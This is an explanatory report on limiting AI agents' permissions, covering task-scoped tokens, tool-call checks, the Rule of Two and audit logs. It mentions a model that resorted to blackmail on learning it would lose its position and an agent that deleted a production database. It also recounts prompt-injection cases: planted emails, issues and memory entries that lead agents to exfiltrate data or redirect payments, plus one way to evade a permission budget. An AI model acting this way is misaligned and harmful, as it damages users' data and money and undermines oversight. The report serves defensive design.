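About six of the guide's 22 practices, such as reducing stress or watching for trouble at work, fit agents badly because they depend on employees' feelings, personal circumstances or conduct as people. An agent won't show resentment before it deletes a volume, for example. Comparing agents to employees can also make companies too trusting. Employees often earn more access through years of good work, but an agent's good record is a weaker reason for trust if a supplier can replace the model behind it overnight.

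Human motives are still sometimes a helpful guide to what to test. In CERT's case records, losing a job is the most common source of stress, with 375 incidents, followed by resignation with 245. The blackmail scenario also began when the model learned it was about to lose its position. Models learn from human writing, so they may copy a human pattern whether or not they have anything like human feelings. The remedy is different, though, because a company has to tell an employee about a dismissal but can keep its replacement plans out of an agent's mailbox.

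The "insider" label can also be applied too broadly. Cyera uses the Hugging Face break-in as its main example of an "AI insider", but the agents were insiders only at OpenAI, which had given them their access. Hugging Face had given them no access, and they broke in through an unknown flaw and stolen credentials, as ordinary intruders would. Insider controls at OpenAI and defences against outsiders at Hugging Face would therefore both have been relevant.

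On balance, "insider" describes an agent's access well but does little to explain its behaviour. Dana's company can decide what her agent may do without settling whether the agent could ever want to harm anyone. It can consider what would happen if the agent took the worst action its permissions allow, and remove any permission that the renewal brief doesn't need.

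## Credentials limited to one task

A security team could remove every permission the renewal brief doesn't need, but it would have to repeat the work for Dana's next request. Task-scoped credentials automate this by giving the agent a new, short-lived token for each job.

### From Dana's request to a temporary token

For the renewal brief, a well-designed system would work like this:

1. Dana states the task. The host records her sentence before the agent reads any email or file.
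2. A trusted component outside the agent's model works out the permissions. This could be a fixed template for renewal briefs or a small, separate model that sees only Dana's sentence. It chooses read access to this customer's mail, contract and records, and permission to create one document.
3. Dana's role sets the upper limit. If account managers can't open payroll files, the component can't add them, whatever the request says.
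4. An issuer, usually the authorization server, creates a token with those permissions and a lifetime of perhaps 15 minutes.
5. The tools present the token with each request, and the mail, document and customer systems refuse anything it doesn't cover.
6. The token expires, or the host cancels it as soon as the brief is finished.

The agent's model shouldn't decide its own permissions, even though it has the most information about the job, because it also reads strangers' emails. A planted line that can make it send prices to an outsider can also make it request permission to send mail. If it could approve its own request, the limit would fail just when Dana needed it. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat a model's output only as an input to the authorization decision, so the model can request more access but something else has to grant it.

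The agent also needs a way to identify itself before it has a token for the task. Surapani and colleagues recommend a separate credential that proves only which program is running. If that credential could also open Dana's mailbox, it would be another broad, permanent token.

A short token lifetime mainly protects against someone who steals the token later. It protects much less against harm by the agent itself. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, so a 15-minute token that allowed the deletion wouldn't have prevented it.

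### Five kinds of limit

"Can read mail" is a very loose description of what Dana's agent needs. Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should authorize each tool call separately, and their review covers several limits that an ordinary scope leaves out. This table applies those limits to the renewal brief.

| Limit on | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | The agent can search mail but has no tool for sending it | Emailing the contract to a stranger |
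| The call | It can create one document in the next 15 minutes | Creating hundreds, or coming back next week |
| The arguments | Every mail search must name this customer | Searching the mailbox for passwords |
| The data returned | The customer system leaves out bank details | Leaking details the brief never needed |
| Onward delegation | A helper agent that summarises the contract can read only that file | Passing Dana's whole mailbox to the helper |

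Limits on returned data also need to cover hostile text. The customer's email is a legitimate source for the brief, but it shouldn't be able to authorize a new action. Surapani and colleagues propose tracking where text came from so the system can check whether a stranger's words prompted a tool call.

Onward delegation can go wrong even without an attacker. The main agent may give its helper a vague description of the task and a token that doesn't identify Dana. One possible remedy is a macaroon, a token to which the holder can add restrictions. The main agent could add "this file only" before passing the token on, if the document system can enforce that restriction.

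### A test on 600 office tasks

Working out the permissions is the hardest part to automate. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested in September whether a small model could do it.

The test used 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company. A language model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it required, from a list of 15 that included reading a database and sending external email. Independent experts relabelled the requests and agreed with the model almost completely. Noyan gave each permission a risk weight of one, two or three, and the weights add up to 31.

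The system granted a permission only if it passed three checks: a fixed limit for the department, a classifier that read the request, and a few rules against risky combinations. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

| How the system chose permissions | Weighted permissions removed |
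|---|---|
| All 15 for every task | 0% |
| Department limit only | 27.9% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% |
| Department limit and classifier | 84.4% |
| Both, plus rules against combinations | 84.4% |

Noyan calls these percentages "attack surface elimination", but they only measure how many permissions the system took away, including ones the task needed. A system that refused everything would score 100%, so the 84.4% should be read alongside the wrong denials. When the department limit and classifier were used together, 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Because there were so few tasks, that rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

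Using a baseline that grants all 15 permissions also somewhat overstates the classifier's benefit, because many companies already have some limits by role. Department limits are a fairer baseline, and the classifier still removed 78.3% of the weighted permissions that remained under them, which is a large improvement.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use: wrong denials in fewer than 10% of tasks, and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90. No setting met both. At the recommended setting, RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.915 but wrongly denied a permission in 21% of tasks, even before the department limits applied.

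Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, with six examples in its instructions. At the setting used for the main comparison, Haiku wrongly denied a permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for RoBERTa-large, but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large. A simple method based on word frequencies did worse than both models overall, with wrong denials in 43% of tasks.

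Some of the errors came from permissions that were too broad. "Read a database" covers both a product catalogue and a payroll table, so even a perfect classifier would have to grant too much or too little. That permission accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess. When Noyan modelled a fixed list of approved recipients for external email instead of relying on the classifier, wrong denials fell from 21% to 18% and precision rose to 0.940. Dividing permissions more finely may therefore help more than using a bigger model.

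Noyan tested no attacks. Every request was legitimate, so the 84.4% says nothing direct about how many attacks would fail. An attacker who could change the task description could get the classifier to grant too much, as Noyan acknowledges. This matters most for agents that start work when an email arrives, because a stranger may then have written the task. The department limit would still hold in that case, although it added only 0.2 points on top of the classifier in the test. (Even those 0.2 points came from two tasks in which the limit removed something the task needed.)

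The classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments, so nobody knows how well it would work in a new one, let alone in a real company. Still, training took only about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The classifier also doesn't have to improve as the agent becomes more capable, because it judges Dana's request rather than the agent's reasoning.

### Progent and AgenTRIM check the agent's tool calls

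Parkinson and colleagues note that most research on least privilege for agents puts enforcement outside the model. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules on both tools and their arguments. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, and ordinary software checks each tool call against them. If no rule allows a call, Progent blocks it.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

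Both the Slack post and the forwarding require new permissions, and both requests came from an email. Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove whether new rules allow anything the old ones didn't. Progent applies a change automatically if the new rules are narrower, but an approver has to accept any expansion. The planted message may mislead the model that writes the rules, but the model can't add permission to forward the inbox without approval.

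Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard test with simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so users would be spared many of the prompts that make people stop reading.

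These tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models may gain less because they resist more attacks unaided. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, for example, succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The perfect result with human review depends on a careful reviewer, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts were not careful.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct rules and warns that hostile text could loosen them during an update. The approval step reduces much of the risk from hostile text, but only if the approver rejects the looser rules. Progent also does not stop attacks that change the agent's written answer without triggering a forbidden tool call.

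*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach to limiting tools. It first runs the agent in a controlled setting to find out which tools the agent has and what they really do. Across 500 test agents, it found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. By default, it labels read-only tools as low risk and tools that change something as high risk.

While the agent works, low-risk tools usually stay available. A high-risk tool becomes available only if the agent proposes using it and a separate model judges that the call fits the task's progress. On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions with attacks, few attacks succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. However, it took about 1.85 times as long to run and cost twice as much.

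The default labels don't account for the harm that reading can cause. EchoLeak sent data out through a request to load an image, and a tool that only opens web pages could do the same. A company can change the labels and should probably mark any tool that contacts outside addresses as high risk.

Like GitHub's read-only mode, Progent and AgenTRIM limit what the agent can ask its tools to do but don't reduce the permissions of the token those tools use. They work better alongside a narrow credential than in place of one.

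### PAuth checks the amount and the recipient

PAuth puts the check in the bank or other service that receives the request. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that ordinary OAuth scopes are the wrong kind of limit for agents. A user who wants to send $100 to Bob has to grant the agent permission to transfer any amount to anyone. A $500 cap would still let the agent send $499.

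Their main example is a request to pay a quarter of the user's Citi balance from a Chase account. Each bank receives the request and uses a language model to turn it into code. Ordinary software then uses the code to work out exactly which calls to expect. Citi reports the balance in a signed message that the agent can't alter. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $101, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

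Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a budget check. PAuth stopped all 634, meaning it would ask the user about them. When the requests were complete, it allowed the legitimate calls without asking in all 100 tasks. With the original AgentDojo wording, it did so in only 71, because the other 29 requests left out details. One asked the agent to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" without saying which ones.

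The 71% is probably closer to everyday use than the 100%, because people rarely write complete instructions. It may be somewhat low, since AgentDojo deliberately includes tasks that refer to instructions elsewhere, but "prepare the renewal brief" is vaguer than many of those tasks. PAuth suits a payment with a definite amount and recipient much better than a search through Dana's files.

The perfect blocking rate also depends on strong assumptions. The user must check every request before submitting it, and each service's model must translate the request correctly. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause an extra prompt rather than an unauthorised payment, which is plausible because PAuth blocks anything unexpected. Translation costs between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task. The system also reduces privacy, because every participating service receives the whole request, including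 parts meant for other services.

### Keeping the secret out of the model's sight

A credential can leak if it enters the model's context, because copies may end up in the conversation history, logs or generated code. With a credential vault, the agent only names the connector to use. A separate program adds the credential after the request has left the agent's environment, and sends it only to the service it belongs to.

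*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 27 September test of a vault of this kind, made by the researchers' employer, Corvic AI. Code in the agent's environment called GitHub successfully without holding a credential. The researchers then searched the program's settings and 12 common file locations for the secret and didn't find it. It also didn't appear when they sent requests to three services that repeat back whatever they receive.

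All 16 security checks gave the expected result, but one of the two connectors didn't work because the vault put the key in a request header and FRED, an economic data service, requires it in the web address. The failure leaked nothing, but a developer who needs the data might respond by pasting the key into the chat, which the vault is meant to prevent.

Sixteen checks by the product's maker are a useful demonstration, not proof that the vault is secure. Kenney and colleagues say much the same, and they didn't test redirected requests or run a standard set of prompt injections. They are also frank about how little a vault does for excess permission. On their 25-point scale, the threat from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the threat from an over-privileged connector fell only from 20 to 15. (These scores are their own judgement, not measurements.)

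If PocketOS had kept its token in a vault, the agent wouldn't have found it in an unrelated file. But if the company had connected the agent to Railway through the vault with the same token, the agent could still have deleted the database without seeing the token.

A vault also collects many credentials in one place, much as Salesloft did. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had accessed users' stored secrets without authorisation. Narrow, short-lived tokens would make such a store less useful to a thief.

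### What the standards offer in late 2026

Standards already exist for several parts of a task-scoped system. OAuth token exchange lets a program trade one token for another, such as one that works only with the customer database. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, lets a program include details such as an amount and a recipient in its request for permission. Sharma and colleagues object that these values must be known in advance, so a task with several steps could require a new approval for each call.

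The current authorization rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) date from July 2026. WorkOS, which sells login software, explains that the tokens are short-lived and tied to one connector, but a token for a mail connector can still open the whole mailbox. Hosts are also supposed to request only the scopes they need, but MCP doesn't define how to work those out from a task.

The July revision mostly tied tokens more closely to the services that issued them. For example, a host must not reuse its login credentials with a different authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), none of the revision's six authorization changes introduced a new concept. Some of the changes help with long tasks, for instance by explaining how to request refresh tokens. Refresh tokens make access last longer, so a company that wants a credential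 to end with the task has to arrange this itself.

Cross App Access, which Okta developed, lets a company approve an agent's connections to other applications, so employees don't have to approve each one. Dana signs in through her company's identity provider, the service that manages its employees' logins. The provider checks the company's policy and gives the agent's host a signed statement, which the host exchanges for a token from the other application. An administrator can see and control these connections in one place.

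*Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025) presented central management as part of making MCP work for large companies as well as hobbyists. Auth0, which belongs to Okta, links MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization to Cross App Access. Descope, another identity vendor, says Enterprise-Managed Authorization is now an official MCP extension. It could prevent employees from connecting unapproved agents, but an administrator can still approve far too much access.

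The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to software and AI agents. The paper proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments, so companies could not adopt it as a standard.

Companies can therefore buy or build most of the parts, but no widely adopted standard turns a sentence like Dana's into a set of permissions. Surapani and colleagues identify the same gap, noting that services have no common vocabulary for a task's purpose. Progent works with several popular agent frameworks, and Noyan has published the classifier, but neither paper reports use by a real company. The best available adoption figure still comes from EMA, where about a third of respondents reported task-specific access, though some may have meant a permanent account with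 narrow permissions.

### When the prediction is wrong

When a task changes partway through, as with the disputed invoice in Dana's mail, the system can start with narrow permissions and add others one at a time, as Progent does. Each addition requires a decision, however. For research tasks, it may make more sense to let the agent read fairly widely within one customer's records but strictly limit what it can send or delete.

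Wrong denials are a more serious obstacle, because they give people a reason to go back to a broad token. At Noyan's rate of 23%, a developer with 1,000 tasks a year would have 230 interrupted. If each interruption took six minutes, as in the GitHub calculation, the developer would lose 23 hours, worth $2,300. That is less than the $4,750 a year that the narrow token saved in that example, so the company should accept the interruptions, even though the developer would prefer the broad token.

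It would therefore be a mistake to let each developer decide whether to use the system. A company could first run it in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, which records what the system would have denied without blocking anything. After a few weeks, the company could enforce the limits on routine jobs with few wrong denials and leave the others for later. This delays some of the protection, but if the system interrupted nearly a quarter of all tasks on its first day, the company would probably stop using it within a month.

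### When the service offers only broad permissions

Older systems create a different problem, because an issuer can't grant a permission that the system doesn't recognise. For example, the Railway tokens that Crane complained about couldn't be limited to managing domains, so even an issuer who predicted the task perfectly couldn't have created a safe token.

A company can put a proxy, a program that passes requests along, in front of such a system. The proxy keeps the broad token and forwards only the calls the task allows. Sharma and colleagues suggest this for websites that don't support PAuth. This approach works only if the agent can't reach the system any other way, and anyone who takes over the proxy gets the broad token. That is still better than leaving copies of the token on every developer's laptop, since one proxy is easier to guard.

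Someone also has to write the proxy's rules, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that mistakes in such rules can create new vulnerabilities or break legitimate work. A company with dozens of old systems should probably start with the few where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

### When the permissions are right and the result is wrong

An agent can also do harm with only the permissions its task requires. Suppose the customer's email contains a planted false claim that Dana's company has already agreed to a 40% discount. The agent has to read the email and write the brief, so it could include the false discount without making a forbidden call. Neither Progent nor a perfect task-scoped token would stop it.

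The narrow token would still keep the mistake inside one document. The agent couldn't send the offer to the customer or change the price in the sales database. But Dana has to check the discount before she uses the brief.

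## Limits on permissions held together

Suppose Dana asks her agent to answer a customer's email about renewal terms. The agent has to read the email, look up the contract and send a reply, so a task-scoped credential would rightly include all three permissions. None of them is alarming alone, but together they are enough for a theft, because an attacker could plant an instruction in the email to look up confidential prices and send them to a stranger.

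An agent can split a forbidden goal into permitted steps and delegate some of them to sub-agents. A check that examines one action at a time, with no record of earlier steps, will allow every step. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own design for controlling agents' access to shared data.

### The Rule of Two

The best-known limit on combinations is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on the "lethal trifecta" and on a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser. It says that within one session an agent should have at most two of these properties:

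- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model no longer has any of the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and its actions need, at a minimum, approval from a person or another reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

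In its main example, Email-Bot, an assistant that summarises and answers mail, receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For someone like Dana, who gets mail from new customers every week, the assistant is useful only under the last of these restrictions.

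The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's rule also counts changes of state, so it applies to an injected agent that deletes files or makes payments. A strict reading also covers the renewal brief, because saving a document changes state. Dana's company could ask her to approve the document before the agent saves it, or decide not to count a draft that only she can open.

Companies can enforce much of this with controls they already have. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) matches each property to a setting in Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Tool authorization limits what content the agent reads, access roles limit which sensitive data it can reach, and rules on outgoing traffic limit its external communication.

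### Is any pair of properties safe?

Willison (2025), in his blog series *Prompt injection*, liked the rule "a lot" but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm even if it has no access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property also covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

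The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on what a company counts as sensitive. A public code repository contains no private data, yet an agent that can change it could harm everyone who uses the code. If the company counts the repository as sensitive, any agent that reads strangers' text and can edit the repository already has all three properties.

The rule also doesn't prevent mistakes. The PocketOS agent deleted a database without any hostile text, so an agent with only the second and third properties could have done the same. Meta acknowledges this and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute. It also mentions the danger of users blindly confirming warnings, which is a serious problem given that Claude Code's users accept well over 90% of permission prompts.

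Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available. He cites a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere got past 12 published defences against injections and similar attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of those defences, the original publications had reported attack success rates near zero. An advantage of limiting permissions is that it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

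### Elastic least privilege

The Rule of Two either allows or forbids a combination of permissions. In October 2026, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed a system called elastic least privilege, which also makes access harder to obtain as an agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. Their paper reports no trial of the system, and its example comes from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration.

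The design has five main parts:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions the agent always holds, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling lists what it may never hold, including the three properties in the Rule of Two together. The organisation's security team sets it.
- A lease is the time limit on each extra permission. In the example, an agent can keep read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20.
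- The budget pays for extra permissions by the minute and refills steadily. If it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all of them.

Each extra permission has a weight, *w*: 1 to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer, which means changing settings or other people's access. The authority held above the baseline, which the paper calls the extension, is the sum of these weights:

*e* = Σ*w*

An agent with one extra read and one extra write permission therefore has an extension of 4.

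The cost also depends on "stiffness", *s* = 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. For a combination of three properties, this gives:

| Properties present | φ | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| Three | 1 | Infinite, so the issuer refuses |

Finally, repeated requests cost more. Each permission has a hardening factor, *h*, which starts at 1. In the example, every earlier request adds 0.25, and that addition halves every 30 minutes. The full cost per minute is:

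cost = *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

### A build fix and an attack

The paper applies this to the coding assistant on GitHub. The assistant's baseline lets it read issues in two public repositories, so every session starts with untrusted input. The budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 a minute.

At minute 40, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in one of the public repositories. The assistant requests read access to the code. Six minutes later, having found the fault, it requests write access, which would also let it communicate externally because anyone can read the repository. The hardening factor for the second request is 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 1.22.

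| Minutes | Extra access | Calculation | Cost per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read | 1.5 × 1 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) | 14 | 84 |

The repair uses 93 units of the budget. If the assistant had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. The budget easily covers either plan, so the difference matters only if the assistant tries to use fewer units.

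The attack resembles the Pacman theft. At minute 90, the assistant reads a planted issue containing instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. It starts requesting read access to one private repository a minute. The stiffness is 3 because the assistant has both untrusted input and private data, and the rapid requests raise the hardening factor from 1.16 for the first repository to 2.97 for the eighth. By the eighth, the assistant is using 49.3 units a minute.

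The issuer grants a request only if the remaining budget covers ten minutes at the new rate. By the paper's formulas, a ninth repository would raise the rate to about 59 units a minute, or about 590 over ten minutes, but only about 450 units are left. The issuer therefore asks the owner for approval instead. The budget runs out just after minute 110, and the assistant loses access to all eight repositories.

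By that time it could have read everything in them. The ceiling prevents the theft. When the assistant tries to open a public pull request at minute 96, the issuer refuses because the request would add the third property, which is not allowed however large the budget is.

The budget is a much weaker defence than the example suggests, because holding access uses it up by the minute, while copying a small repository takes seconds. Under the same settings, if the hijacked assistant gave up access to each repository after five seconds, it could read all 48 private repositories in four minutes and use about 85 units. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that disclosure can happen in seconds, and they recommend forbidding access whose misuse is irreversible, or requiring approval for each use.

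### Why giving back a permission isn't enough

At minute 125, the assistant tries again to open a public pull request. It lost access to the private code 15 minutes earlier, but the issuer still refuses because withdrawing a permission doesn't remove information the agent has already read, and the code may remain in the model's context.

A session therefore keeps every property it has had until the host discards the context. The assistant can't get around this by starting a new session, because the issuer creates one only when the owner starts a task. Sub-agents also inherit the session's properties. The limit works only if the assistant's memory disappears with the session. In the CoSnitch attack, a web page planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, and those instructions could then enter a later session that looked clean.

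The rule can also be stricter than necessary. Meta would let an agent browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it first permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. An agent following a planted instruction could then read private data but couldn't send it anywhere. Under elastic least privilege, the issuer would still refuse access to the private data, because the session would count as able to communicate externally. A simple list of the session's past properties doesn't record their order, which affects whether data can leak.

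### Who sets the prices, and do agents respond?

The weights are a policy choice, not an estimate of how likely or damaging an attack is. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa accept that the exact numbers are arbitrary. The ceiling holds whatever the weights are, but badly chosen weights could interrupt people too often or let an agent get too much access.

Even careful people disagree about which weight applies. For a related study, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues had a language model label tools as read, write or administer, and an independent rater then classified 150 of them. The rater agreed with the model on 82%. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the rater chose "administer" for a tool the model had labelled "write", which would triple the tool's weight from 3 to 9.

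Three weights may also be too few. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, used an over-privileged tool in 45.7% of the tasks where that tool bypassed a safeguard, but in only 13.1% of those where it affected more people or systems than necessary. Writing directly to a personnel database and using the normal personnel system both count as writes, so the weights give an agent no reason to avoid the direct route unless someone labels it "administer".

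A wrong property label is worse than a wrong weight, because the ceiling relies on the label. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image address in Copilot's answer. A company that had labelled Copilot as unable to communicate externally would have unknowingly allowed the forbidden combination.

Some evidence suggests that agents respond to costs assigned to tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues added a label and a cost score from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. This reduced premature use of stronger tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, whereas similar notes about response times did not. But on most models, the main effect was to delay use of the stronger tool until the agent had tried every weaker one.

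The agents in that study had no budget to spend, and the costs didn't change with the permissions they held. Nobody has tested whether an agent would return permissions early to save units. Relying on agents to do so during an attack would be risky anyway, since a planted instruction can tell the agent to ignore the price.

### Combinations across several agents

Every agent in a team can comply with the Rule of Two while the team as a whole breaks it. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents that pays a firm's suppliers. It runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked security proofs, although the proofs don't cover the test version. Only the email agent can read suppliers' messages, and it has no private data and can't change anything. The other four have private data and can make changes, but they can't open the mailbox.

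However, the agents pass text to one another, so a supplier's words can reach all four. Alhindi tested this with an email containing a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the agent changed the account 7 times. The attacker received no money in the test because the team had already approved the invoices with the old details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

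Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts only a few fields, such as the invoice number and total. In another 40 runs, the note reached nobody and no account changed. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The 7 in 40 comes from one email and one old model, GPT-4o mini, so it isn't a general rate.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a more general way to find such combinations before the agents start work. It arranges a company's systems in a tree and measures how far apart two actions are:

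distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both systems, and *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Parisel calls this distance a "blast radius", although it doesn't measure damage. In the paper's example, Finance and Engineering are both part of Operations, which is at depth 1. With a multiplier of 1.75, an action in Finance and an action in Engineering are 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, apart. Two actions that share only the top of the tree, at depth 0, are 0.875 apart.

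The method then maps which agents can influence each other. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages, provided the greatest distance between the relevant actions is at least a threshold the company has chosen. An agent counts as having the permissions of every agent it can reach along these arrows.

Each agent has to stay within a distance limit, and someone has to authorise each arrow. The company also checks for what Parisel calls collusion, which doesn't require intent. In one example, an agent requests a release and writes evidence for the review, and a second agent reads that evidence and decides whether to approve the release. Both agents are well within the limit of 0.5, but the method flags them because the first can influence the approval of its own request. An attacker could exploit this by planting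 an instruction in the first agent.

Parisel tested the method only on ten invented agents, so nobody knows how many false alarms a real company would get. Another odd gap in the method is that reading a record and deleting it are zero distance apart. The larger obstacle is probably making the map, which requires an accurate list of a company's agents and their permissions. Many companies don't even have a list of their agents.

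### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

Another way to break up a dangerous combination is to keep risky tools out of the model's sight until the task calls for them. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call their version risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. Ordinary software uses these to find the cheapest route to the goal, where the cost is:

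number of steps + λ × total risk

Low, medium and high-risk tools count as 0, 1 and 4, and the company chooses λ. The software then shows the model only the tools for the next step. It also hides any medium or high-risk tool until a trusted source has confirmed a particular fact. For example, it hides the email-sending tool until that source has confirmed the recipient.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools. For the attacks, they used a simple program that always followed a planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible. Every method below completed all the ordinary tasks.

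| Tools the agent could see | Average risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next step on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware causal gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

Tests with seven real language models gave the same 25% and 0% for the last two methods. This agreement is unsurprising, because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, and the 25% is the share of attack tasks that Iyer and Babu had built with a dangerous shortcut. They wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves, and haven't yet tried an independent benchmark.

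The value of λ also matters. At 0.5, the software selected the dangerous shortcut and then hid the tool that the shortcut required, so half the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed.

The protection also depends on who can confirm a fact. When the attacks forged the confirmation, their success rate went back up to 25%. In the benchmark, reading an email can confirm the recipient, based on the message's metadata. An agent replying to a stranger would then have the sending tool, and gating doesn't control what it writes. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the risk levels also don't account for tools that are harmless separately but harmful together. Their method can delay when an agent gains the third property, but it doesn't forbid the agent from having all three at once.

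### Useful tasks that need all three

Dana's reply to her customer needs all three properties, as do many of the jobs companies want to give agents. A support agent reads a complaint, looks up the account and issues a refund. A coding agent reads a public bug report, studies private code and publishes a fix. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background work where stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

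The hardest cases are tasks in which the agent is supposed to take instructions from outside text, because a planted instruction looks just like the ones the user wanted it to follow. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a test task in which the agent must ask a colleague how to change a default text editor and then follow the answer. It notes that some benchmark tasks depend on untrusted content nobody can verify, so no agent can complete them with a safety guarantee. Attacks on *Trident* (2026), a design that divides an agent's work among three language models, succeeded most often on tasks whose plan came entirely from outside content, at rates of 13.9% to 27.8%.

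Stricter designs stop more attacks but also block harmless work. In the same tests, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, which fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside text. But designs of that kind completed few tasks, and in 574 runs a policy refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data.

For most office tasks, narrowing the third property is better than removing it. The limit has to cover how the agent can use each tool, as well as which tools it has. When Alhindi gave agents only the functions each task needed, the success rate of attacks on a standard benchmark fell from 48% to 7%, but about half of the attacks that still succeeded used the task's own payment function to pay the attacker. A support agent, for example, could be allowed to issue refunds only to the original card and below a fixed amount, with a person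 approving anything larger.

Dana's agent could reply only to the customer who wrote, and read only that customer's records during the session. A planted instruction could then make it reveal only the customer's own file. That could still be awkward if the file includes the largest discount Dana is allowed to offer.

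## Audit logs and incident response

Suppose the customer learns the largest discount Dana may offer. Her agent answered the customer's email that afternoon, so it is the most likely source, but Dana could have sent the figure herself. To find out, the company needs an audit log, a lasting record of each action, who or what took it, when, and with what authority.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

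Surapani and colleagues trace an agent's authority through five layers: the person who asks for the task, the company that sets up the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool or service that carries out the call. For each call, an investigator also needs to know the operation, its target and arguments, the credential's scope and the time. According to the review, few documented deployments can reliably trace an action to a person, keep it within the authority that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

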